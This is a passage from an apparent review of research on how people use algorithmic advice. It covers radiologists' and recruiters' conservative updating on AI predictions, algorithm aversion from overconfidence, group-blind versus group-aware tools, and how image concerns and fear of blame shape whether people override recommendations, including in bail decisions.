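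Conservatism alone cannot explain that harm. A person who moves in the right direction but not far enough will miss some improvements, but a perfect updater would also have changed every decision that person changes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared several versions of Grether's formula. In the best-fitting version, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the X-ray. They gave the prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own information a weight of 0.88. A weight of 0.26 means that advice that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only about 1.8.

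Radiologists who neglect the overlap between the AI's information and their own can even revise a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. By itself, that prediction is evidence for the abnormality. But if the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives a higher figure for such shadows, the prediction may be a reason to worry less. In 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction supported one conclusion by itself and the opposite conclusion once the researchers accounted for what the radiologist already knew. In these readings, access to the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they had updated their beliefs perfectly, their error would have fallen by about 0.09.

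Open distrust of the AI probably doesn't explain why the radiologists gave its advice little weight. Before starting, they saw a summary of its performance and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% later described it as inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists also lowered their estimates of the chance of disease when the AI rated disease very unlikely, which they might not have done if fear of lawsuits had made them unwilling to rule it out.

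The weakest part of the analysis is the estimate of how much each radiologist should have changed their assessment in response to the AI. Nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an image, so the researchers inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist gave without the AI. If those probabilities left out something that the AI also picked up, the estimated weights could be wrong. The finding that assistance did not raise average accuracy does not depend on this step, and neither does the calculation of who should handle each case. According to that calculation, either the radiologist alone or the AI alone should usually decide, and only rarely a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

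### Advice from an unexplained source

The radiologists saw probabilities, but many tools show only a label, with no indication of how certain it is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how people respond to such labels. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) 377 US residents looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They then saw the message "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" and could revise their estimate.

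The AI was right about 76% of the photographs. Participants left 79% of their 60,252 estimates unchanged after seeing its advice. If an estimate above 50% counts as a guess of "over 21", their accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, ten points below the 76% they would have achieved by always following the AI. Many of the unchanged estimates did not reduce accuracy, because participants seldom changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, and a larger change in those cases would not have altered their guess.

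When the AI disagreed, people's responses did not fit the odds formula. The "over 21" label was 2.75 times as common for people who were over 21 as for people who were not. If the label were independent of what participants had seen, it should have raised an estimate of 45% to 69%, and an estimate of 2.5% to only 7%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved up by about 8 points, while those who started at 10% or below moved much further, from an average of 2.5% to 32%. By the log-odds test, people gave the advice too little weight when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain. Those who seemed nearly certain may have been less sure than their estimates suggested, since participants typically gave the first estimate after about four seconds.

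A different rule described the average response better. Under this rule, people whose estimate already agrees with the label keep it, and the others move part of the way towards the lowest probability they think the label implies. In the version that fitted best, "over 21" implied at least 68%, and people covered 41% of the distance. If the recruiter followed this rule, the man would move from 40% to 51% and the woman from 20% to 40%, so he would again get the job and she would not. The rule captured 95% of the predictable variation in people's average responses, compared with 42% for Grether's formula with an added bias term. But the formula fitted about a third of the participants better.

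Half of the participants also learned how accurate the AI was, overall and for each age group. This had almost no effect on how they updated or how accurate they became. Kovach and colleagues point out that these figures are not enough to calculate the right answer, because the participant and the AI were judging the same photograph. A participant would also need to know how often the AI gives each label to faces that look to them like this one. Without that knowledge, there is no single correct posterior, and 69% and 7% are only what the formula gives for independent evidence. Recruiters face the same problem when an employer publishes a tool's overall accuracy and expects them to work out how much weight to give its advice.

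### Advice without a right answer

The log-odds test works only for questions with a right answer. There is no right way to divide up a pension, so Choi and colleagues instead measured the influence of AI advice by comparing participants who were randomly recommended the aggressive portfolio with those recommended the conservative one. The two groups would choose similar portfolios on average if the advice had no influence, and their portfolios would differ as much as the recommendations did if everyone followed the advice completely.

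On average, 37% of the difference between the recommendations was reflected in participants' final portfolios, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 43%. The share ranged from about 28% to 40% for individual features such as expected return, volatility and the number of products held. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference. The method does not require anyone to state a probability, and it separates the effect of the advice from changes people would have made anyway on a second look.

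However, the 37% measures only how much influence the advice had. A cautious person who received the aggressive portfolio had good reason to follow it only partly or not at all.

### Misjudging one's own skill and the tool's

Decision-makers may also give advice little weight because they reason correctly from mistaken beliefs about how informative it is. A recruiter who thinks the "top" label is only three times as common among top performers as among others should multiply the odds by 3. The log-odds test cannot distinguish this recruiter from one who knows the true figure and fails to use it. Agarwal and colleagues do not establish whether their radiologists held mistaken beliefs or failed to use correct ones.

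Asking people how accurate they think the tool is can help explain their conservatism. Kovach and colleagues did so at the end of their experiment. Participants who had received no information about the AI answered 67% on average, and those who had learned the true figure of 76% still answered 68%. If a tool is equally accurate for both answers, its label should multiply the odds of that answer by 3.2 when the tool is right 76% of the time and by 2.1 when it is right 68% of the time. Underrating the AI could therefore account for part of the conservatism. Participants who thought the AI more accurate gave it more weight, and those more confident in their own first estimates gave it less.

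People can also overrate the choices they made before seeing the advice. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, which was true of only about 3%. Those who were mistaken changed their portfolios as much as other participants did but moved less towards the advice. Choi and colleagues asked about this belief after the decision, so some participants may have adopted it to justify their choice. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which radiologists' experience and unassisted accuracy did not reliably predict who would gain from the AI. Radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

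These are correlations. To test whether overconfidence causes people to reject an algorithm, researchers have to change people's confidence. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, did this in an online experiment with 754 people in the role of managers. Other participants, the "workers", had completed two kinds of puzzle and then a job task that mixed them. Each manager studied the full results of 20 workers, then chose who to hire from each of 20 pairs, knowing only the workers' gender and their scores on the two kinds of puzzle. A choice was correct if the hired worker had done better at the job task.

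A simple statistical formula was given the same choices and the same facts as the managers, but it had also been fitted to data on several hundred workers. It was right 67% of the time, against 56% for the managers. Afterwards, the managers guessed how many of their choices were right, then decided whether to be paid for one of their own choices or one of the formula's.

Only 34% of managers handed over to the algorithm, and those who thought they had done well were less likely to do so. In a separate group who learned their true scores before deciding, 50% handed over. The increase came from managers who stood to gain from the switch, and feedback had the largest effect on those who had overestimated themselves. Showing another group the algorithm's formula instead had no significant effect. Dargnies and colleagues conclude that overconfidence can be a substantial barrier to the use of algorithms.

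Letting the algorithm decide would have made hiring more accurate but not more balanced between men and women. Women were 63% of the better performers in the pairs that the researchers constructed, compared with 56% of the managers' hires and 85% of the algorithm's. The algorithm had correctly learned that women did slightly better at the job task than men with the same earlier scores, but when the scores in a pair were very similar, this small advantage often decided which candidate it chose.

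The managers also had to accept or refuse the algorithm for the whole set, unlike a recruiter who can override one recommendation at a time. They had little money at stake. A correct hire paid £2, so the algorithm's extra 11 percentage points of accuracy were worth about 22 pence to the average manager, and even a slight preference for making one's own choices could outweigh that. Half of the managers still refused the algorithm after learning their own score. They were not told the algorithm's score, so some may have underrated the algorithm, while others may have understood that it was better and still wanted to decide for themselves.

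## Checking whether a group-blind algorithm reduces disparities once people use it

The formula that outperformed the managers in that hiring experiment used each worker's gender. Many employers would not allow this, because leaving gender out seems like the obvious way to stop a tool from treating men and women differently. An algorithm is group-blind if its inputs exclude protected characteristics such as gender, and group-aware if they include them. A group-blind algorithm that makes the decisions itself must treat two people who differ only in gender the same way. But if it only advises a recruiter, the recruiter still knows each candidate's gender and may believe that men are better at the job.

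### Why designers leave out protected attributes

One reason is legal. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes two kinds of harm that anti-discrimination law recognises in fields such as lending. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, to make decisions. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral process produces unequal outcomes for different groups. Developers usually guard against disparate treatment by leaving protected attributes out of their models.

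People may also prefer a blind algorithm for a moral reason, even if it leads to worse outcomes. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2020) describes the view that it is wrong in itself to give people benefits or burdens because of their group. Anyone who instead judges algorithms by their consequences first needs to know how a blind algorithm affects the final decisions.

Computer scientists call the use of group-blind algorithms "fairness through unawareness". Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, note that researchers have long criticised it as insufficient. Many also expect it to make predictions less accurate for every group, since the algorithm has less information.

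### Inputs that reveal the missing attribute

Removing an attribute is often not enough because other inputs, known as proxies, can stand in for it. Sharma's examples are ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the first name on a CV and notes that a combination of inputs, such as someone's browsing history, can reveal gender even if no single input does.

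An input can be a strong proxy for group membership for a few people but a weak one for everyone else. Most women did not attend a women's college, so knowing whether an applicant attended one is little help in guessing most applicants' gender. But nearly all applicants who did attend one are women, and a flexible model could learn to treat them differently. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore proposes judging each input by the value that reveals most about group membership instead of by the input's average association with the group.

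The cut-off has to allow for the size of the group. Suppose a lender flags any input with a value for which at least 95% of people belong to the group. If the group makes up half of all applicants, the value must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. If the group makes up 3% of applicants, the value must be about 614 times as common, so the lender would miss most proxies for small groups. Sharma fixes this ratio, B, and lets the cut-off vary with the group's share of applicants, π:

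cut-off = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the cut-off is still 95% for a group that makes up half of applicants, but falls to 37% for one that makes up 3%.

Deleting every proxy would also remove useful information. For example, the length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but also indicates their age. Sharma suggests trimming this figure so that it reveals less about age but still helps the prediction, and develops an automated way to adjust other inputs with the same aim. Lenders and their reviewers also generally accept some proxies, such as credit scores, even though these differ between demographic groups.

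### What a biased person learns from each tool

A group-blind algorithm may fail to reduce disparities even if it uses no proxies for group membership. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows why with a model of a decision-maker who overestimates the difference between two groups.

In the simplest version, a recruiter estimates how well a candidate will score on a job test and tries to minimise the squared error. The algorithm has the scores of n earlier candidates, half of them men and half women, who were otherwise like this one. The blind algorithm reports the average score of all n, while the aware algorithm reports the average for the candidate's own gender. In both cases, the recruiter knows the candidate's gender and combines the reported average with her prior beliefs by Bayes' rule.

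| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | True gap: men's average score minus women's | 2 points |
| δ | The gap the recruiter believes in before using the tool | 10 points |
| σ² | Variance of individual scores around their group's average | 225 |
| τ² | Variance of the recruiter's prior belief about each group's average (higher means less certain) | 25 |
| n | Number of earlier candidates in the data | 54 |

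Disparity here means the difference between the estimates for a man and a woman who are otherwise alike. If the company uses the tools' figures directly, the blind tool produces a disparity of 0 because it reports the same figure for everyone. The aware tool produces an average disparity of Δ, or 2 points.

The order changes when the recruiter uses them. Suppose she expects men to average 60 and women 50, while the true averages are 61 and 59. The blind tool gives 60 for everyone, which is higher than the 55 she expected overall. She concludes that candidates are better than she thought, but learns nothing about the difference between men and women. Because she is equally unsure about both groups, she raises both estimates by 3.75 points, and the disparity stays at δ, or 10 points.

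The aware tool reports 61 for a man and 59 for a woman. The recruiter's new estimate for each is a weighted average of her prior and the tool's figure, and the expected disparity is:

disparity with the aware tool = (σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) ÷ (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

Here n/2 is the number of earlier candidates of each gender. She weights her old belief by σ² and the data by (n/2)τ². With 27 candidates of each gender, (n/2)τ² is 675, which is three times σ². The disparity is therefore (10 + 3 × 2) ÷ 4, or 4 points.

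| | Man | Woman | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 61 | 59 | 2 |
| Recruiter without a tool | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Blind tool alone | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Aware tool alone | 61 | 59 | 2 |
| Recruiter with the blind tool | 63.75 | 53.75 | 10 |
| Recruiter with the aware tool | 60.75 | 56.75 | 4 |

If the recruiter hires anyone she expects to score at least 55, she will hire the man whichever tool she uses, but she will hire the woman only if she uses the aware one.

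The aware tool helps more when there is more data and when the recruiter is more open to changing her mind. With 270 earlier candidates of each gender instead of 27, the disparity falls to 2.3 points. With 27 of each and a recruiter who is much surer of her beliefs (a τ² of 1 instead of 25), it falls only to 9.1. Conservatism also weakens the effect. A recruiter who gives the tool's evidence half the weight it deserves, but otherwise matches the one in the main example, ends with a disparity of 5.2.

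### Reversing the trade-off between fairness and accuracy

In the model, the trade-off designers often expect between accuracy and smaller disparities can exist for the tools by themselves but disappear once a biased person uses them. The next table uses the same recruiter and 270 earlier candidates of each gender. The error is the average squared error minus the 225 that comes from differences between individuals, which neither tool can predict.

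| | Average disparity | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tool alone | 0 | 1.4 |
| Aware tool alone | 2 | 0.8 |
| Recruiter with the blind tool | 10 | 16.4 |
| Recruiter with the aware tool | 2.3 | 0.8 |

When this recruiter makes the decision, the aware tool is better than the blind tool on both equal treatment and accuracy. A company that automated the decision would have to choose between the two goals, because the blind tool would provide equal treatment but the aware tool would be more accurate.

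The trade-off does not always exist under automation either. Splitting the data by gender halves the number of people behind each average, which makes the averages less reliable. Used alone, the aware tool is more accurate than the blind one only if the true gap exceeds 2σ/√n, which in this example requires more than 225 earlier candidates. With the original 54, the blind tool alone is both more equal and more accurate.

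A similar problem can arise when the recruiter is only slightly biased. With 54 earlier candidates, a recruiter who believes in a gap of 2 to about 5 points makes more accurate estimates with the blind tool, because its average is more reliable and she has little bias to correct. But she still produces a larger disparity than she would with the aware tool. Giving the tool group information therefore reduces both disparity and accuracy, which reverses the usual trade-off for her employer.

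### When the result holds and when it fails

Gillis and colleagues prove a more general result that holds even if the recruiter's beliefs do not follow a bell curve. Suppose she would still expect a gap of at least δ after learning the exact overall average, and the true gap is at least zero but less than δ. With enough data on both groups, the aware tool will almost certainly leave a disparity below δ, while the blind tool will leave one of δ or more. If the true gap is above zero, the aware tool will also make her estimates more accurate, even though the tools alone would present the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

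The proof holds only if the recruiter overestimates the gap. If she believes there is no gap when the true gap is 2 points, the aware tool in the first example raises her disparity from 0 to 1.5. Her estimates become more accurate, but the result is worse for an employer who wants similar candidates treated equally.

The recruiter must also be open to persuasion. The theorem can fail if she has what Gillis and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which rules out the truth before she sees any data. If she assigns zero probability to the gap being small, no amount of data will convince her that it is.

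The model also assumes that she wants accurate estimates. Suppose a manager knows that the true gap is 2 points but marks every woman down by another 6 because he prefers to work with men. His disparity will be 8 points with either tool, because he has no mistaken belief for the aware tool to correct.

Finally, the recruiter learns only from the prediction for the candidate in front of her. In reality, she might see hundreds of predictions and notice, for instance, that the blind tool reports high averages for types of candidates who are mostly women. She might also find out how the people she hired performed. Either kind of information could correct her beliefs without an aware tool, although she would learn little about the candidates she rejected.

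The aware tool moves the recruiter towards the gap in its training data, which may not be the real one. If the data consist of supervisors' ratings and the supervisors underrated women, the tool will pass their bias on to her. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that biased data could change the conclusion about whether to include group membership.

A small gap in estimates can also become a large gap in hiring, because a slight advantage can decide many choices between closely matched candidates. This happened with the formula that Dargnies and colleagues tested. An employer who adopts a group-aware tool therefore needs to check who gets hired as well as what recruiters believe.

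### An experiment with maths scores

Gillis and colleagues tested their idea with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a six-question maths test. The test-takers came from an earlier study of 207 men and 189 women. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles listing a person's age, gender and education, and the average score of a group of earlier test-takers, which stood in for the algorithm. According to Gillis and colleagues' 2022 preregistration, participants' pay depended on their squared error, so they could expect to earn most by reporting their best guess.

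The study had six conditions, which differed in the average that participants saw. The average covered all earlier test-takers, those in the same age range as the test-taker, or those with the same age range and education. In each case, some participants saw a single average for men and women together, and others saw the average for the test-taker's own gender. The researchers planned to assign 375 people to each of the two conditions based on age alone, and 125 to each of the other four. Because everyone learned the overall average at the start, participants who received that same average as their "assistant" got almost no help from it.

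The researchers chose 12 male and 12 female profiles with the same mix of ages and education. Among the test-takers, however, women were less likely than men to have a four-year degree, so the set contained too many women with four-year degrees. To correct for this, the main analysis weights each profile by how common it was among the test-takers. When the researchers repeated the analysis without weights, the results were quite different.

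| | With a blind average | With an aware average | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted to match the test-takers | Women rated lower than men | No detectable difference | Women higher |
| Unweighted, with ages and education balanced | Women and men rated about the same | Women rated higher than men | Women higher |

The weighted results fit the prediction. Participants with blind averages underrated women as a group, and this disparity disappeared with aware averages. It also shrank as the blind averages accounted for more characteristics. Participants with aware averages still underrated women relative to their actual scores, which suggests they used only part of the information.

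The unweighted results show that participants did not rate women below similar men. Gillis and colleagues attribute the weighted disparity to participants misunderstanding how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender. Educated women, particularly older ones, did better than educated men.

Such a mistake can create a disparity between groups without creating one between similar people. Suppose, for illustration, that participants guess 70% for anyone with a degree and 50% for anyone without one. If 60% of men and 40% of women have degrees, the average guess will be 62% for men and 58% for women. Participants treat men and women with the same education alike, but they will still underrate women as a group if a degree is associated with a larger advantage for women than for men.

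This makes the experiment weak support for the model's central claim. The model concerns people who rate a woman below an otherwise identical man, and on average these participants did not, so the experiment does not show an aware tool correcting that prejudice. By the model's measure of disparity, the aware averages increased the difference between similar men and women, from about zero to a gap in women's favour. The formula predicts this increase for people who underestimate a true gap, so the experiment does support the idea that people learn about groups from aware tools and not from blind ones.

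The researchers also did not ask participants what they believed about men and women before showing them the averages. A later hiring experiment, registered with the AEA RCT Registry as *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), measured those beliefs directly.

These results come from the March 2023 version of the paper, which labels them preliminary. Gillis and colleagues posted a revised version that September with the same main conclusions. In a talk with the same title, Gillis (2025) described an analysis that explicitly models the person's preferences and how they update their beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves. Gillis again found that excluding group information may fail to reduce disparities and can increase them in some contexts.

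### Testing the tool together with its users

Regulators often require a person to make the final decision but test the algorithm as though it decided alone. Gillis criticised this mismatch in *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, required human intervention in high-impact federal decisions, but its bias tests covered only the automated system. She argues that impact assessments should cover the person and the algorithm together. The same argument applies to other constraints on a tool's output, such as a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women, because a recruiter still chooses from the list.

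An employer could run such a test with the files of past employees whose performance it knows. It would first ask recruiters how large a gap they expect between men and women, then randomly assign them to work with the blind tool, the aware tool or neither. It would then compare how they rated men and women with matching files, and how they rated men and women on average across its usual mix of applicants. It needs both comparisons because, in the maths experiment, the aware averages appeared to remove a disparity in the weighted results but to create one between matched profiles. Comparing the ratings with actual performance would show which tool made recruiters more accurate.

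Even if the group-aware tool did better, the employer might not be able to use it for real hiring, because disparate treatment law restricts basing decisions on a protected attribute. People who think using group membership is wrong in itself would also object.

Another option is to hide gender from the recruiter as well as from the tool. In the model, the blind tool leaves a disparity only because the recruiter can see each candidate's group. However, hiding gender may reduce accuracy. UvA Economics and Business' *Bias is not colour blind* (2025), a university summary of research by Rabinovitch and colleagues, reports that ignoring gender and race led people to make worse selection decisions. Gender is also hard to hide after the first stage of hiring, because recruiters will usually learn it when they interview candidates.

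## Identifying tastes and incentives behind overrides

Hiding applicants' gender would stop a recruiter who prefers to work with men from acting on that preference, but giving him a better prediction might not. He may already estimate correctly that a woman has a 70% chance of being a top performer and still reject her because he would rather work with a man.

### A decision rule with a personal term

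Suppose the company loses $10,000 if it rejects a top performer and $10,000 if it hires someone who turns out not to be one. If p is a candidate's chance of being a top performer, the recruiter hires when:

$10,000 × p − $10,000 × (1 − p) + t > 0

The first two terms are the company's expected gain from hiring instead of rejecting. The personal term, t, is what hiring this candidate is worth to the recruiter personally, and it is negative if he would rather not hire her. Rearranging gives p > 50% − t ÷ $20,000, so every $1,000 of reluctance raises his threshold by five percentage points.

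Now suppose the tool recommends 100 women, and the recruiter correctly puts their chances at evenly spread values between 50% and 100%.

| Personal term | Threshold | Recommended women rejected | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| −$1,000 | 55% | 10 | $5,000 |
| −$6,000 | 80% | 60 | $180,000 |
| −$10,000 | 100% | 100 | $500,000 |

A small personal term changes the decision only in close cases, where hiring and rejecting are about equally good for the company. A term six times as large makes the company's loss 36 times as large, because it changes more decisions and the additional cases are less close.

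A more accurate tool would not change t, but it could make t matter less often by moving more candidates' predicted chances of success close to 0% or 100%. A recruiter with a t of −$6,000 would hire a woman who was certain to succeed, because the company's gain of $10,000 outweighs his reluctance. If his t were −$10,000 or lower, no prediction would change his decision.

### Four reasons for the same rejection

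A personal term of −$5,000 raises the threshold to 75%, so the recruiter rejects the woman with a 70% chance of success. He may dislike working with women. He may worry that colleagues will think he lets the software do his job, or that his manager will blame him if she fails. Or the job may include training new staff, which the tool, built to predict sales, does not account for. The firm cannot tell from its records which of these reasons applies, or whether he instead mistakenly believes her chance is only 45%.

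The following measurements could separate these explanations.

| Source of the personal term | What to measure or vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of a group | Ask for each candidate's chance of success, then compare men and women with equal answers | The recruiter hires fewer women at the same stated chance |
| Concern for image | Randomly vary whether others can see how often he follows the tool | He follows it more or less when others can see |
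| Fear of blame | Randomly vary who must answer for a bad result | His overrides change with his responsibility |
| Another legitimate aim | Record his reason at the time, then measure the outcome he cites | His overrides improve that outcome |

None of these methods is foolproof. A recruiter can disguise a dislike by stating a low probability of success, so researchers usually pay people for accurate estimates. A recruiter who hires fewer women than men at the same stated probability could also have a legitimate aim that the estimate leaves out, unless the researchers make predicted performance the only thing that matters.

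Comparing decision-makers with each other can reveal tastes without asking them for probabilities. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers two people who share the same beliefs about applicants. If one approves more men but fewer women than the other, their tastes must differ. If one is stricter with both groups, the comparison reveals nothing about their tastes, even though both may dislike the same group.

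Unequal treatment at one company does not prove that its own managers are prejudiced. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reviews models that build on Gary Becker's 1957 account of employers with discriminatory tastes. In some of these models, job-seekers cannot instantly find every employer, and a few prejudiced employers can lead all the others to make different offers to equally productive people.

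Researchers can also measure unequal treatment in courts, because courts often assign cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release most defendants, so the conduct of those they release helps researchers estimate the risk of a whole group. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this approach in New York City and attributed two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment rather than differences in risk. With a further model that relies on more assumptions, they found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

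Overrides that serve another legitimate aim are easy to mistake for stubbornness. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, 12 participants ignored the AI's recommendations. One senior surgeon objected that many such decisions rest on values rather than data. A judge may likewise treat a defendant's youth as a reason for leniency even if it predicts reoffending. Better predictions do not settle such disagreements. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) uses a mathematical model to show that disagreement about the ideal decision can by itself limit the detail in an algorithm's recommendations, which makes the final decisions less precise.

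### Being seen to follow an AI

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, isolated concern for image by varying what an evaluator could see. In the experiment, 450 US freelancers each sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories. After each choice, they saw the answer of an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. An HR specialist then scored them, and the scores influenced who received a second job at double the pay. For some workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy; for the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

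Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on the AI was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Visibility also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%, and they did not become better at choosing when to switch. Always following the AI would have given 85% accuracy, 8.6 percentage points more than workers achieved when their reliance was visible. Visibility accounts for 2.7 of those points. The other 5.9 must have other causes, because workers fell short by that much even when their reliance was private.

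The workers gave up this accuracy even though they knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist also knew about their good track record did not help.

Their fear may have been realistic. Almog later asked some rehired workers to rate others. Raters were more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly, and their pay depended partly on their partner's accuracy. They still penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. A worker who expects this penalty should switch only if the AI's chance of being right is at least 33 percentage points higher than their own. For example, the worker would keep an answer with a 52% chance of being right even if the AI's answer had an 85% chance.

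To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a trait to emphasise in public feedback on their profiles. Workers who expected the feedback to mention their use of AI were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence in their own judgement. However, the instructions had reminded these workers that heavy reliance on AI might concern employers, which could have influenced their choice.

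People care about their image for reasons beyond their careers. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog found that image concerns led participants to disregard AI advice even when other people's opinions had no effect on their pay.

### Fear of blame

Concern for image made these workers follow the AI less, but fear of blame can make people follow advice more. A surgical resident interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, despite having no idea how accurate it was. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on an AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. One was also unsure how a written record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect their liability.

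In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. Worse information cannot easily explain a change that follows the electoral calendar. But an election raises both public attention and the risk of losing office, so the pattern does not show whether judges were worried about their image or their jobs.

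Judges may also cite a tool to defend a decision they prefer for other reasons. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges selectively used risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. In such cases, agreement with the score does not show that the score changed the decision.

### When a recommendation raises the cost of a mistake

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person for whom a mistake is worse if it goes against the tool's advice. Their main example is a judge who can either detain a defendant (the safe option) or release them (the risky one).

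Suppose detaining someone who would have behaved well does society 1 unit of harm, and releasing someone who commits a crime or misses court does 3. Let m be the chance that the defendant would do either if released, given everything the judge knows, including the recommendation. The expected harm is 3m from release and 1 − m from detention, so release is better when m is below 25%.

Now suppose the tool recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and it goes wrong, he suffers an extra personal cost, Δ, such as public criticism. He therefore releases only if (3 + Δ)m < 1 − m, which gives:

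m < 1 ÷ (4 + Δ)

If Δ is 3, his threshold falls from 25% to 14%. He will detain defendants with a risk between 14% and 25%, although releasing them would be better for society. The recommendation has already raised his estimate of m by as much as the evidence warrants, so the lower threshold makes him follow it too much. He may learn something in court that reduces a defendant's risk to 20% and still detain the defendant.

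McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger Δ never makes people follow advice less and never reduces society's expected loss. The extra loss has no effect on a judge who is certain of the right decision, since he expects no mistake. In difficult cases, it can make advice worse than no advice. Suppose both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, half of all defendants would commit misconduct, the judge alone is right 80% of the time, and the tool is right 60% of the time using separate evidence. When they disagree, the judge is right 73% of the time. But if either kind of mistake adds 1.7 to his loss when he has gone against the tool's advice, he will always follow the tool, and his accuracy will fall from 80% to 60%.

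The extra penalty could come from institutions. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from accepted practice is more exposed to a malpractice suit, and a hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the tool recommended the candidate. The penalty could also be psychological. People often feel losses more strongly than gains, and a judge may measure both relative to the recommended action. If he feels losses twice as strongly, the 3 units lost through a mistaken release feel like 6, which is equivalent to a Δ of 3.

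McLaughlin and Spiess expect decision-makers to face worse consequences for going against cautious advice than for going against lenient advice. If a judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, nobody will see how that person would have behaved. Likewise, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit.

In the main model, an override is penalized only if it turns out to be wrong. If every override is penalized, for example by requiring a long form, a person may follow a recommendation they know is mistaken. And if the judge weighs the possible harms differently from society, pressure to follow the tool can improve decisions by correcting part of that difference.

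### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Recommendations usually arrive together with new predictions, which makes it hard to test whether the recommendations change incentives. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies an exception in Kentucky. A checklist there already classified defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and court officers could give this risk level to the judge in a short phone call. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money for the release of low- or moderate-risk defendants, a decision Albright calls "lenient bail". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the checklist calculated risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

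Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Compared with high-risk cases, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of this increase could come from judges who had previously ignored it.

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants who scored 13 on the checklist, the highest moderate score, with those who scored 14, the lowest high score. Before the law, having a moderate rather than a high score raised the chance of lenient bail by 6.5 percentage points, partly because the risk label changed. After the law, it raised the chance by 12.7 percentage points. The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is an estimate of the recommendation's effect.

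This estimate still includes any effect of judges starting to consider the risk level. Albright therefore looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. With this adjustment, the recommendation's effect at the upper cut-off was between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above that cut-off received lenient bail, the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal cases.

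Judges also became more lenient when the tool could add almost nothing to what they already knew. For defendants accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

Albright explains these results with a model in which a judge is blamed for a defendant's misconduct after lenient bail but not after harsh bail. Suppose harsh bail leads to detention half the time and the judge counts each detention as a loss of 1, so harsh bail has an expected loss of 0.5. If misconduct after lenient bail is a loss of 4, the judge will be lenient only when the risk of misconduct is below 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame, reducing that loss to 2, the threshold rises to 25%, although the judge's beliefs about the defendant have not changed. As Albright says in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), some of the blame for a lenient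 choice may pass to the legislature.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation exposes people who depart from it, while in Albright's it protects people who follow it. Both effects make following the advice more attractive without changing anyone's prediction.

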